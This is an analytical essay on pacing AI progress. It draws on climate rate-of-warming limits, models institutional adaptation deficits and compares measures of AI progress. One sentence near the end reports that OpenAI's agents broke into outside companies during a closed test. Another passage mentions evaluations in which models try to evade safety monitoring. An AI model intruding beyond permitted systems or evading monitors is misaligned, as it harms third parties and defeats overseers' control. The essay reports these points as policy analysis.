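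That reading is doubtful. Yohe also tested a looser window with the same maximum of 0.2°C per decade but one more degree of total warming allowed. Staying inside it cost only $2.25 trillion on the same middle forecast, so the speed limit was fairly cheap on that forecast. Most of the tighter window's expense came from its lower temperature ceiling and from having to slow down so early to meet it.

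### Why governments kept the level and dropped the rate

In 1996 the European Union adopted the 2°C limit but no limit on the rate of warming. Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C* describes this as the figure's first appearance in politics, although the Dutch government had adopted it five years earlier. The 2015 Paris Agreement also limits only the level of warming, to "well below" 2°C and preferably 1.5°C.

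Accounts differ on where the two-degree target started. The MIT Climate Portal mentions a 1970s suggestion by the economist William Nordhaus. Pielke's *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* traces the Paris figure to the WBGU's 1995 statement, while the publisher of Rijsberman and Swart's report credits that report. Both the report and the statement proposed limiting the rate of warming as well as its level, but governments adopted only the limit on the level.

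A limit on the rate would have forced governments to act much sooner, which probably counted against it. Swart and colleagues calculated what the EU's goal implied for emissions in 2010. Under the temperature limit alone, all of the IPCC's standard scenarios were still acceptable in that year, so governments could in theory put off strict controls. If developing countries followed a middle scenario, adding a limit of 0.15°C per decade would have let industrialised countries emit about 5% more than in 1990, while a limit of 0.1°C per decade would have required them to emit over 40% less.

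There was also little research to support any particular rate. When Heij and colleagues reviewed the 2°C target for the Dutch parliament, they left the rate out because "too few relevant studies are available", even though a limit on it had been official Dutch policy since 1991. A rate is also harder to observe because temperatures vary naturally from year to year. A government has to average over a decade or more to tell how fast the climate is warming, so it would detect a breach years after it began.

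A limit on total warming then became much easier to use. *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (2009) showed that peak warming depends on the total amount of carbon people emit and hardly at all on when they emit it. A trillion tonnes would most likely cause 2°C of warming, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9°C, and people had already emitted about half of that amount. Governments could now turn a temperature limit into a single carbon budget and divide it among countries and years. They can't do the same with a limit on the rate of warming, because the maximum rate depends on peak emissions.

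In the same year Steffen Kallbekken and colleagues argued that governments should revive the rate limit and use it alongside a cap on total emissions. A cap alone does not distinguish between reaching 2°C in 2050 and reaching it in 2150, although the later date would give a forest an extra century to move. Governments did not take up the proposal.

Since then the world has warmed faster than any of the limits allowed. Piers Forster, a climate physicist at the University of Leeds, and colleagues reported in 2025 that human activity had warmed the planet by about 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024. This is nearly three times the Dutch limit and close to what the IPCC predicted in 1990 if the world did nothing. It is also almost twice what the WBGU's formula would permit at 1.5°C of warming. According to the research organisation WRI, 2024 was the first single year in which warming exceeded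 1.5°C.

### From forests to institutions

Climate policy could do without a target rate of warming because it could set a target level instead. Temperatures more or less stop rising once people stop adding carbon to the air, so governments could agree on a final temperature and argue about the path later. Most supporters of pacing AI expect progress to continue and have no final level in mind. They therefore cannot replace a limit on the rate with a fixed budget, and have to use the rate itself, which climate negotiators found the hardest quantity to use.

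Calculating backwards also requires a model that links what people control to what they want to limit. The German group calculated temperature from carbon with three equations, using constants fitted to much larger climate models. AI developers can control how much computation they use and when they release a model, but no comparable equation converts those choices into the number of years by which a court or a school falls behind.

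A limit shaped like the German WBGU's would still be useful for AI. Nardo's cap rises by the same percentage every year regardless of how well society is coping. Under a WBGU-style limit, AI could advance quickly while institutions were nearly up to date, but it would have to slow down as their adaptation deficit approached the largest one people would tolerate.

A pacing rule would also have to specify the period over which it measures the rate, and the climate work suggests that this can matter more than the limit. Swart and colleagues allowed their scenarios to exceed 0.15°C per decade for two decades, which permitted emissions equivalent to 12.4 billion tonnes of carbon in 2010. Raising the limit to 0.2°C increased this to 14.4 billion, while keeping it at 0.15°C and allowing a third decade of violations increased it to 16.7 billion. Similarly, a developer that makes one tenfold jump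 in training and then stands still for five years complies with a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year if the regulator averages over five years. If the regulator checks every year, the jump is five times the limit.

The biggest difference is that institutions can change their pace of adaptation more than forests can. An oak forest spreads at a speed that depends on seeds, distance and the time a tree takes to mature, and it cannot start early in response to a forecast. It has a fairly stable adaptation capacity, meaning the most adjustment it can complete in a year, however far behind it is. A regulator can hire more staff, issue temporary rules or begin work before a model comes out, but it can also lose its budget or spend two years in litigation. A legislature can even slow down the technology itself. A past lag is therefore much weaker evidence about an institution than about a forest.

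It is also harder to tell when an institution has finished adapting. In IMAGE, a cell has adapted once the vegetation that suits its new climate is growing there. There is no agreed description of a court or school that suits a given level of AI, so anyone measuring an institution's lag has to write one first.

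## Calculating a maximum rate from a lag

The highway example assumed that the department needs four years for each improvement in cars, however many others it is still working on. Many institutions slow down when work piles up, and some speed up under pressure. These changes in pace can affect the maximum rate as much as the length of the lag does.

The calculation treats the adaptation deficit like water in a bathtub. AI progress flows in, completed adaptation flows out, and the deficit, D, is the amount in the tub. If AI advances by g units a year and an institution completes a units of adaptation a year, then:

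yearly change in D = g − a

Any unit of progress works for now, as long as the units can be added together. The result depends on what determines a, and three simple assumptions cover most of the possibilities.

### Fixed delay, proportional response and fixed capacity

Suppose a school board revises its rules exactly L years after each new AI ability appears. At any moment, it has dealt with only the abilities that are at least L years old. Its deficit D is the progress of the last L years, so at a steady rate g, D = gL. The highway example assumes this kind of fixed delay.

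Other institutions work harder the further they fall behind. A company may move more staff to AI problems as complaints increase. If it works at a pace that would clear its current deficit, D, in T years, it completes D/T units a year. The deficit rises until the company completes work as fast as the inflow, g, and then settles at D = gT. T is the time constant of this proportional response. After a single jump in AI, the company makes up 63% of the gap in T years and 86% in 2T.

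A testing laboratory with a fixed number of staff may be able to complete only m units a year. It keeps up while the rate of AI progress, g, is below m, but if g exceeds m, the deficit grows by g − m every year indefinitely, because the laboratory's capacity does not increase with the backlog.

The maximum rate follows from setting the deficit equal to the tolerated deficit, D∗.

| How the institution adapts | Deficit at a steady rate g | Maximum rate |
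|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of L years | gL | D∗/L |
| Proportional response with time constant T | rises towards gT | D∗/T |
| Fixed capacity of m units a year | grows by g − m a year if g is above m | m |

A lag therefore determines a maximum rate only once we choose a tolerated deficit, D∗, which is a separate problem. With a fixed delay of four years, the maximum rate is one unit of progress a year if people will accept a deficit of four units, and a quarter of a unit a year if they will accept only one. Anyone who derives a speed limit directly from "Congress takes four years" has implicitly chosen a tolerated deficit. Nardo's cap, combined with an adaptation time of 5 to 10 years, implies a tolerated deficit of one to two orders of magnitude.

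If capacity is fixed, the lag drops out of the formula. The tolerated deficit then determines only how long AI can exceed the limit, which is (D∗ − D)/(g − m) years.

### One agency under each assumption

Suppose an agency's government will tolerate a deficit of 4 units. Depending on which assumption is true, the agency has a fixed delay of 2 years, a time constant of 2 years, or a capacity of 2 units a year. The maximum rate is 2 units a year in all three cases. Now suppose AI advances by 3 units a year, starting when the agency is fully up to date.

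| Years since the start | Deficit with fixed delay | Deficit with proportional response | Deficit with fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

The agency with fixed capacity looks best for the first four years. Its deficit exceeds the tolerated level only at the end of the fourth year, compared with 16 months for the agency with a fixed delay and about 26 months for the one with a proportional response. But its deficit keeps growing, while the other two agencies' deficits level off at 6. A government that judged the fixed-capacity agency on its first three years would probably conclude that it was coping well.

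If the government accepts a deficit of 8 instead of 4, the maximum rate doubles to 4 units a year under a fixed delay or a proportional response, so AI advancing at 3 units a year is within the limit. Under fixed capacity, the maximum stays at 2 units a year, and accepting the larger deficit only delays the breach from year 4 to year 8.

Errors are most likely when someone measures a lag without knowing what produced it. With fixed capacity, a new development waits D/m years while the agency finishes everything ahead of it. In year 1 the wait is six months. An analyst who mistook this for the agency's natural lag and divided D∗ by it would get a speed limit of 8 units a year, four times what the agency can handle. In year 10 the lag is five years, and the same calculation gives 0.8 units a year, less than half of what the agency can handle.

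The formula D = gL is still correct as accounting. It is Little's law from queueing theory, which holds on average for almost any queue that has stopped growing. The risk lies in assuming that L will stay the same when g changes.

### When progress speeds up

So far AI has advanced at a steady rate. If the rate itself grows, no constant lag keeps the deficit constant. Let g grow at a continuous rate k, and suppose the institution responds in proportion to its deficit. After an initial period the deficit also grows at rate k, so its yearly change is kD. Setting this equal to inflow minus outflow gives:

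kD = g − D/T

D = gT/(1 + kT)

Suppose the rate of progress doubles every two years, which makes k about 0.35. When AI is advancing by 3 units a year, the example agency's deficit is about 3.5 units. The deficit would reach 6 units if progress stayed at that rate, but it is still well below that because AI was slower until recently. It is also below the tolerated 4 units, so the agency seems to be within its limit. About four months later, the deficit exceeds the limit. It reaches about 7 units after two years and 14 after four.

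If the agency sped up enough to halve its time constant to one year, its deficit would eventually be about 37% smaller than on the old path, but would still double every two years. It would therefore reach any given deficit about 16 months later than without the reform. To stay within the limit permanently, the agency would have to keep shortening its time constant almost as fast as AI sped up.

An institution with fixed capacity can keep up comfortably at first and then fall behind permanently as AI progress accelerates. If AI starts at 1 unit a year and doubles its speed every two years, an agency with a capacity of 2 units a year has no deficit for the first two years. After that, the deficit grows by more each year. The agency's good performance in the early years is little help in predicting when it will fall behind.

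Whether AI progress is steady or accelerating depends partly on the unit of measurement. Computation that grows fivefold every year is accelerating when measured in operations but steady when measured in orders of magnitude.

### Delays before capacity runs out

An agency can have delays even before progress exceeds m. The fixed-capacity model omits these delays because it treats work as arriving evenly and every task as taking the same time. Several developers may release AI models in the same month, and one of those models may take five times as long to test as the others. Staff time that goes unused in a quiet month cannot be saved for a busy one, so queues form even when the agency has enough capacity on average.

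In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, the time needed for each varies randomly, and one team handles them in order. If the team can handle m cases a year and g arrive, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(m − g) years. For a team that can handle 100 cases a year:

- with 50 cases a year, the average is about a week
- with 95, it is about ten weeks
- with 99, it is a year

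Going from 50% to 95% of capacity therefore multiplies the time by ten, although the number of cases less than doubles. A team that must finish cases within five weeks on average can accept only 90 a year. The maximum rate is m − 1/W, where W is the longest acceptable average time in years, and it is always lower than m. The gap depends on how irregular the work is. Agencies can also handle urgent cases first, which makes the others wait longer.

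Elston and Zhang (2025), in *Ready, willing, and able?*, point out that governments have already committed much of their agencies' capacity to carrying out earlier policies, so an agency's response to new demands depends on how much slack it has. If the team can handle 100 cases a year and old duties take up 90 of them, adding five cases about AI doubles the average time to complete a case, including cases unrelated to AI. The formula should therefore use only the capacity left after existing duties, which may be a small fraction of the total.

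### What a pause does to the deficit

A pause sets g to zero while institutions, ideally, keep adapting. The table shows how a one-year pause affects the example agency when its deficit has reached 6 units. AI advances by 3 units a year before and after the pause.

| | Start of pause | End of pause | Two years later | Same date with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
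| Proportional response | 6.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fixed capacity | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Under a fixed delay or a proportional response, the benefit of the pause is temporary, because the deficit returns to the level set by the speed of progress. Under fixed capacity, the pause leaves the agency 3 units better off than it would have been without it, for as long as the agency has a backlog. But the deficit starts growing again, and two years after the pause it is back to its level before the pause.

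The time a longer pause takes to clear the deficit also depends on the assumption. An agency with a fixed delay is fully up to date after L years. With a proportional response, the deficit never quite reaches zero, because the agency slows down as the gap closes, but it falls from D to the tolerated level D∗ in T × ln(D/D∗) years. For the example agency, going from 6 to 4 takes about ten months. With fixed capacity, reaching the tolerated level takes (D − D∗)/m years. If the government waited until year 10, when the deficit was 10 units, it would need a pause of three years to bring the deficit down to 4 and five years to clear it.

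A slowdown can also reduce the deficit, but only if progress is slower than the agency's capacity. At 1 unit a year, the same reduction from 10 to 4 would take six years. At exactly 2 units a year, the supposed maximum, the deficit would never shrink, because the agency would complete only enough work to stop it growing. An institution that has already exceeded its tolerated deficit therefore needs a rate below m until it is back within that deficit, and only then does the limit of m apply.

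These calculations assume that the institution keeps working at the same pace during the pause. A testing laboratory probably would, since it has a list of models to test. A legislature might turn to other business once AI was no longer in the news, and could end the pause about as far behind as it started.

### Telling the assumptions apart

A long boom provides the most useful test. If work keeps arriving faster than before and the lag stays the same, the institution has a fixed delay or a proportional response. If the lag gets longer every year, the institution has probably reached its capacity. One can distinguish a fixed delay from a proportional response by what follows a single change. With a fixed delay, nothing happens for L years and then the full response comes at once, as when a law comes into force on a set date. A proportional response starts immediately and tails off.

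A US government database of software flaws comes close to this test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists each reported flaw, and its analysts add details such as a severity score, which help security teams decide what to fix first. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). A large backlog developed in early 2024. The analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

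NIST's capacity was not strictly fixed. Its output rose by almost half, but the work grew faster. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Some of the shortfall may have been avoidable. After an audit, an inspector general advised NIST to set clear milestones for the backlog, cut duplicate scoring and stop overlapping with another agency's work, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). An institution's past output can therefore understate what it could do under better management.

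In April 2026, NIST began adding details only to flaws that met certain priority criteria, and moved the backlog of flaws listed before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone who measured the deficit by the length of the queue would have seen it shrink, although nobody had analysed those flaws. A researcher can detect this only by using the same definition of finished work throughout the boom.

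*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar change inside a software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study used records of 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Other engineers normally review new code before it goes into a product. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

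Review became slower, and the queue for careful reviews never returned to its earlier speed. But the company mostly coped by reviewing differently. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each reviewer therefore seemed to have a roughly fixed capacity for careful review, but not for approvals.

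Whether the company had adapted depends on what review is for. If its purpose is to catch errors, AI reviewers may have raised the company's capacity. He et al. found no increase in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, though they warn that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. If its purpose is to help people understand the code they are responsible for, the deficit grew. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between developers who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people involved at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

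### Governments that add policies faster than staff

The largest body of evidence on limited capacity concerns government agencies. In a 2019 book, the political scientists Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach argued that democracies steadily adopt more policies than they abolish, a pattern they call policy accumulation. Politicians gain from announcing a new policy, but the agencies that must carry it out may get no extra staff. In *More Policies. More Progress. More Problems*, a Cambridge University Press summary of the book, they warn of growing backlogs and selective enforcement.

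In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023) compared the growth in environmental and social policies with the capacity to carry them out in 21 countries from 1976 to 2018. By their count, the average number of environmental policies in rich democracies quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and the number of social policies doubled. For environmental policy, they listed 50 targets, such as ozone or the lead in petrol, and the instruments a government could apply to each, such as taxes, permits and bans. They then read the national legislation to see what share of the possible combinations of target and instrument each country had adopted. Portugal's share rose from 2% in 1976 to 33% in 2018.

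The capacity estimate draws on several existing indices, covering, for example, merit-based hiring, tax collection and whether a country has an environment ministry. The gap is the ratio of policies to capacity. It was smaller in countries where the officials who write policies also bear the cost of implementing them and the agencies that implement them have a say in their design. Policies were generally less effective where the gap was wider.

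The ratio is useful for comparing countries, but it cannot supply a value for m. The grid gives a minor permit the same weight as a national ban, and an index of administrative quality does not measure how many inspections an agency can carry out in a year. Calculating a maximum rate would require measuring the workload and output of a particular institution.

Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on overloaded bureaucracies, report that environmental policies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, while social policies grew by 28.3%. Administrative resources stagnated at best and often declined. Agencies kept operating but practised "policy triage", which means putting some duties first and delaying or neglecting others.

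This evidence comes mainly from 157 anonymous interviews that the team held with officials between 2021 and 2023. *Supplementary Interview Methods* (2025) describes the process. About 600 other people did not reply to the invitation. Officials with the heaviest workloads may have had no time to answer, or may have been especially keen to complain, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The team tried to limit bias by inviting people to a study of "policy implementation" without mentioning overload.

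Overload was far from universal. Of the 38 organisations rated in *Overview of the Empirical Evidence* (2026), 12 had a low level of triage, 14 a medium level and 12 a high level. Seven of the eight Danish organisations had a low level, and all six Portuguese ones had a high level. Denmark rarely introduces a policy without the resources to carry it out, and its environmental agency's procedures require policymakers to check whether a new rule is feasible. Portuguese ministries often hand over new duties without money or staff. Similar growth in policy can therefore produce a deficit in one country and hardly any in another, depending on whether the government raises m along with g.

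It is uncertain how often governments do this. *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?* (2025) matched new social policies with budget changes in 15 European countries from 1990 to 2020. About 45% of the adoptions came with an above-average budget change. That counts against treating capacity as fixed, but an above-average increase may still be too small for the new work. Governments provided more money when the issue was prominent in party debates, and less when the government faced a high risk of losing the next election. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, agencies' capacity will depend on how much attention political parties give AI.

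Capacity can also shrink. At Britain's welfare department, staff cuts and constant reforms led to severe triage even though the number of policies barely grew, according to *Triage Bureaucracy* (2026). A pacing policy based on an agency's capacity five years earlier would be too loose if that capacity had since shrunk, even if AI had progressed at exactly the target rate.

The bathtub model also leaves out the continuing work of enforcing new rules. An agency can stop working on a case once it is finished, but a new rule needs inspectors every year it stays in force. Suppose the example agency can at first complete 2 units of adaptation a year, and each completed unit permanently takes up 5% of its original capacity. After about seven years, it has completed 10 units and can complete only 1 more a year. It can never complete more than 20 units without new staff or better methods. The maximum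 rate for such an agency therefore falls every year toward zero unless its budget grows.

Researchers on policy accumulation have also considered limiting the number of new policies, which is their equivalent of pacing. Eighteen democracies have adopted schemes under which a government must remove an old rule for each new one. Knill and colleagues doubt that these schemes do much, because no outside body enforces them and the definition of a rule is often vague. American agencies, for example, got around their scheme by combining several provisions into one rule. The researchers would rather make policymakers responsible for the cost of carrying out their policies. Applied to AI, that would mean allowing faster progress only once someone had paid for the extra inspectors, evaluators and courts.

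## Choosing a unit of AI progress

In the calculations above, AI advanced by 3 unnamed units a year, but a real target rate needs a named unit. "AI doubled last year" could mean several things, each with different effects on a court or a school. If developers used twice as much computing power to train their models, a judge may never notice. If AI went from doing legal tasks that take a lawyer one day to doing tasks that take two, the court may receive many more filings. And if twice as many pupils use AI, a school may have to change its homework even if the models are no better.

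A unit for pacing has to pass four tests, and no existing measure passes all of them. Someone must be able to measure it before a model's release, while there is still time to hold the model back. It should be hard for developers to game. It should keep its meaning for at least as long as the institutional lags, which can run to several years. And a step of a given size should create roughly the same amount of work for institutions whenever it happens, because the formula D = gL adds up several years of progress as if every unit were equal.

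### Computing power

Training compute is the easiest measure to know in advance, since developers must reserve chips before training starts. Epoch AI recommends summarising its growth between 2010 and May 2024 as four- to fivefold a year, but the rate depends on which models one counts. It was 4.1-fold for all notable models and 5.3-fold for models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, because they started small and were catching up with other models.

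Training compute has become a poorer guide to what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than Grok 4, which is a year older. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to training methods improving faster than training runs have grown.

Effective compute corrects for better methods, as Nardo's training footprint did. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale. If scale contributed about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, better methods contributed roughly another 0.35, and effective compute grew about 11-fold a year.

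That estimate is rough, and the correction requires somebody to choose the test on which to compare methods, because a method that saves 90% of the compute needed for mathematics may save nothing on contract law. Outsiders also can't see most of the methods, and a developer close to a limit would have good reason not to disclose its best ones.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting all the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, instead of looking only at finished models. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape a limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting broadly makes the measure harder to game, but it still measures effort, and the same effort produces more progress each year as methods improve.

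### The length of task that AI can finish

METR's time horizon is closer to what institutions face. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people five hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes.

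In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra also reported that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. By November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If the horizon grew at that rate after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, by December.

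These figures are much less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and often guessed how long people would need for them. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. A regulator enforcing a yearly limit could not have told whether a developer had used up the year's allowance or none of it.

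METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore best suited to work that a computer can check, which is a small part of what courts and schools do.

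Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from other test scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. A constant gap would hardly matter for pacing, since the horizon in real work would still grow by the same factor each year as the benchmark horizon. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work is changing more slowly than the benchmark horizon suggests.

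Institutions also differ in how much reliability they need. A hospital cannot use a system that fails half the time, but such a system may be good enough for a hacker who can retry many times.

Equal steps in the horizon don't require equal amounts of work from institutions either. Going from one minute to ten minutes is the same tenfold step as going from one day to ten days. Homework rarely takes more than a few hours, so a school would have to adapt mostly during the early steps. A law firm might hardly notice those steps, then have to reorganise when AI can prepare a whole case.

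### Combined indices

A single benchmark can no longer measure much progress once the best models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 ECI points a year.

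Points on such a scale can be added, as D = gL requires. Percentages of a score are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75. A developer can calculate a model's score after training but before release, though it can also raise the score by training on material that resembles the tests. A gain of 16.6 points could come mostly from mathematics or mostly from medicine, which would create work for very different institutions.

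### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure of AI progress, log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress should therefore be tracked by how well models predict.

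*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. A model reads the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". It does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The score is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower score is better. For the text, OpenAI used source code of its own that the models had not seen in training.

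The table gives the values OpenAI disclosed. The probabilities follow from them and are geometric means.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
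| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | major results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown, but Pachocki expects it to be transformative |

Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to benchmarks because it has remained a consistent measure for years while benchmarks went out of date. He wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor models had reached a named milestone. Developers would then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

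This plan contains no yearly rate. Progress would stop at each limit for as long as safety research needed, so nobody would have to estimate the lag beforehand. Courts, schools and regulators would have to manage with whatever time that research took.

Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics, where solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen to pretraining methods as early as 2027, with alignment and monitoring hardly able to keep up. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also lists his observation that OpenAI's losses had improved at a steeply accelerating rate in 2026.

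*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same curve. Log-perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge, from roughly 0.9 to below 0.8 within about a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that part of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If a new tokenizer made them 10% longer on average, a model at 0.91 would score about 1.0 without getting worse, an increase larger than the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For the same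 reason, OpenAI's numbers cannot be compared with Anthropic's or Google's unless all three use the same text and measure the loss per character.

A more damaging objection is that log-perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed to three OpenAI models with nearly identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.9 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

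Kaplan also expects developers to respond to such a limit, perhaps by training smaller models and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods. He would replace the single number with a capability score such as the ECI, tests in which models try to evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track AI's share of the work of building new models.

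In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on log-perplexity would miss. Ivanov used 19 freely downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers. Among models with the same log-perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Progress would therefore continue at about 52% of its normal speed (range 35% to 75%) even if pretraining stopped improving. Developers under a real limit would put more effort into the later stages of training, so the true figure could well be higher. Ivanov got much the same result with code as with ordinary web text, which weakens another of Ord's worries, that recent models do well in OpenAI's measurements because they trained on more code.

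Perplexity can also be gamed, though real attempts would be subtler than Ivanov's example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be as capable as any other.

Nobody knows in advance what a step means to an institution. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. The lowest achievable value is also unknown. If it is 0.6, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that can still be removed, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only about a sixth. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that nobody can tell from the number what an AI agent will do with access to real systems.

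Log-perplexity is still worth publishing. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin, earlier than they can test finished abilities. Cotra called it a natural metric for many kinds of limit, and Mowshowitz considers it most useful, at first, for comparing models from the same developer. Log-perplexity could give early warning of a large jump, but it is a poor measure of how far a court or a school has fallen behind.

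### Measures of use

Many institutions have to deal with AI only once people use it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. How widespread AI is at work therefore depends on whether one counts firms, occasional users or daily users.

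The effect on profit is smaller and has stopped growing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Use is far more intense inside the companies that build AI. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. This ratio measures how much work people delegate but not the quality or difficulty of that work, so a company could have a high ratio by delegating many short, easy tasks.

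Measures of AI use have a drawback as units for a speed limit because they are available only after release. The share of people using AI also can't rise past 100%, even if those people come to depend on it more each year. But for a labour ministry or a tax office, growth in use probably matches the work these offices will receive better than any test score does.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. A new ability can't put many people out of work until firms have bought it, reorganised jobs around it and learned to trust it. If they are right, a cap on capability is less necessary, because slow adoption already limits how much change reaches other institutions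 in a year.

The profit figures and the gap between occasional and daily use support this. But adoption is not always slow. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output had about three times as many code changes to review within a year.

Some harms also don't require wide adoption. A cyberattack requires only one attacker with a capable model, and the victim may never have used AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, they were running in a closed test, before any customer could adopt them. A security team's workload depends on the most capable AI an attacker can obtain, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives the team no extra time. The same applies to AI that speeds up AI research, since the few companies that matter are among the fastest adopters.

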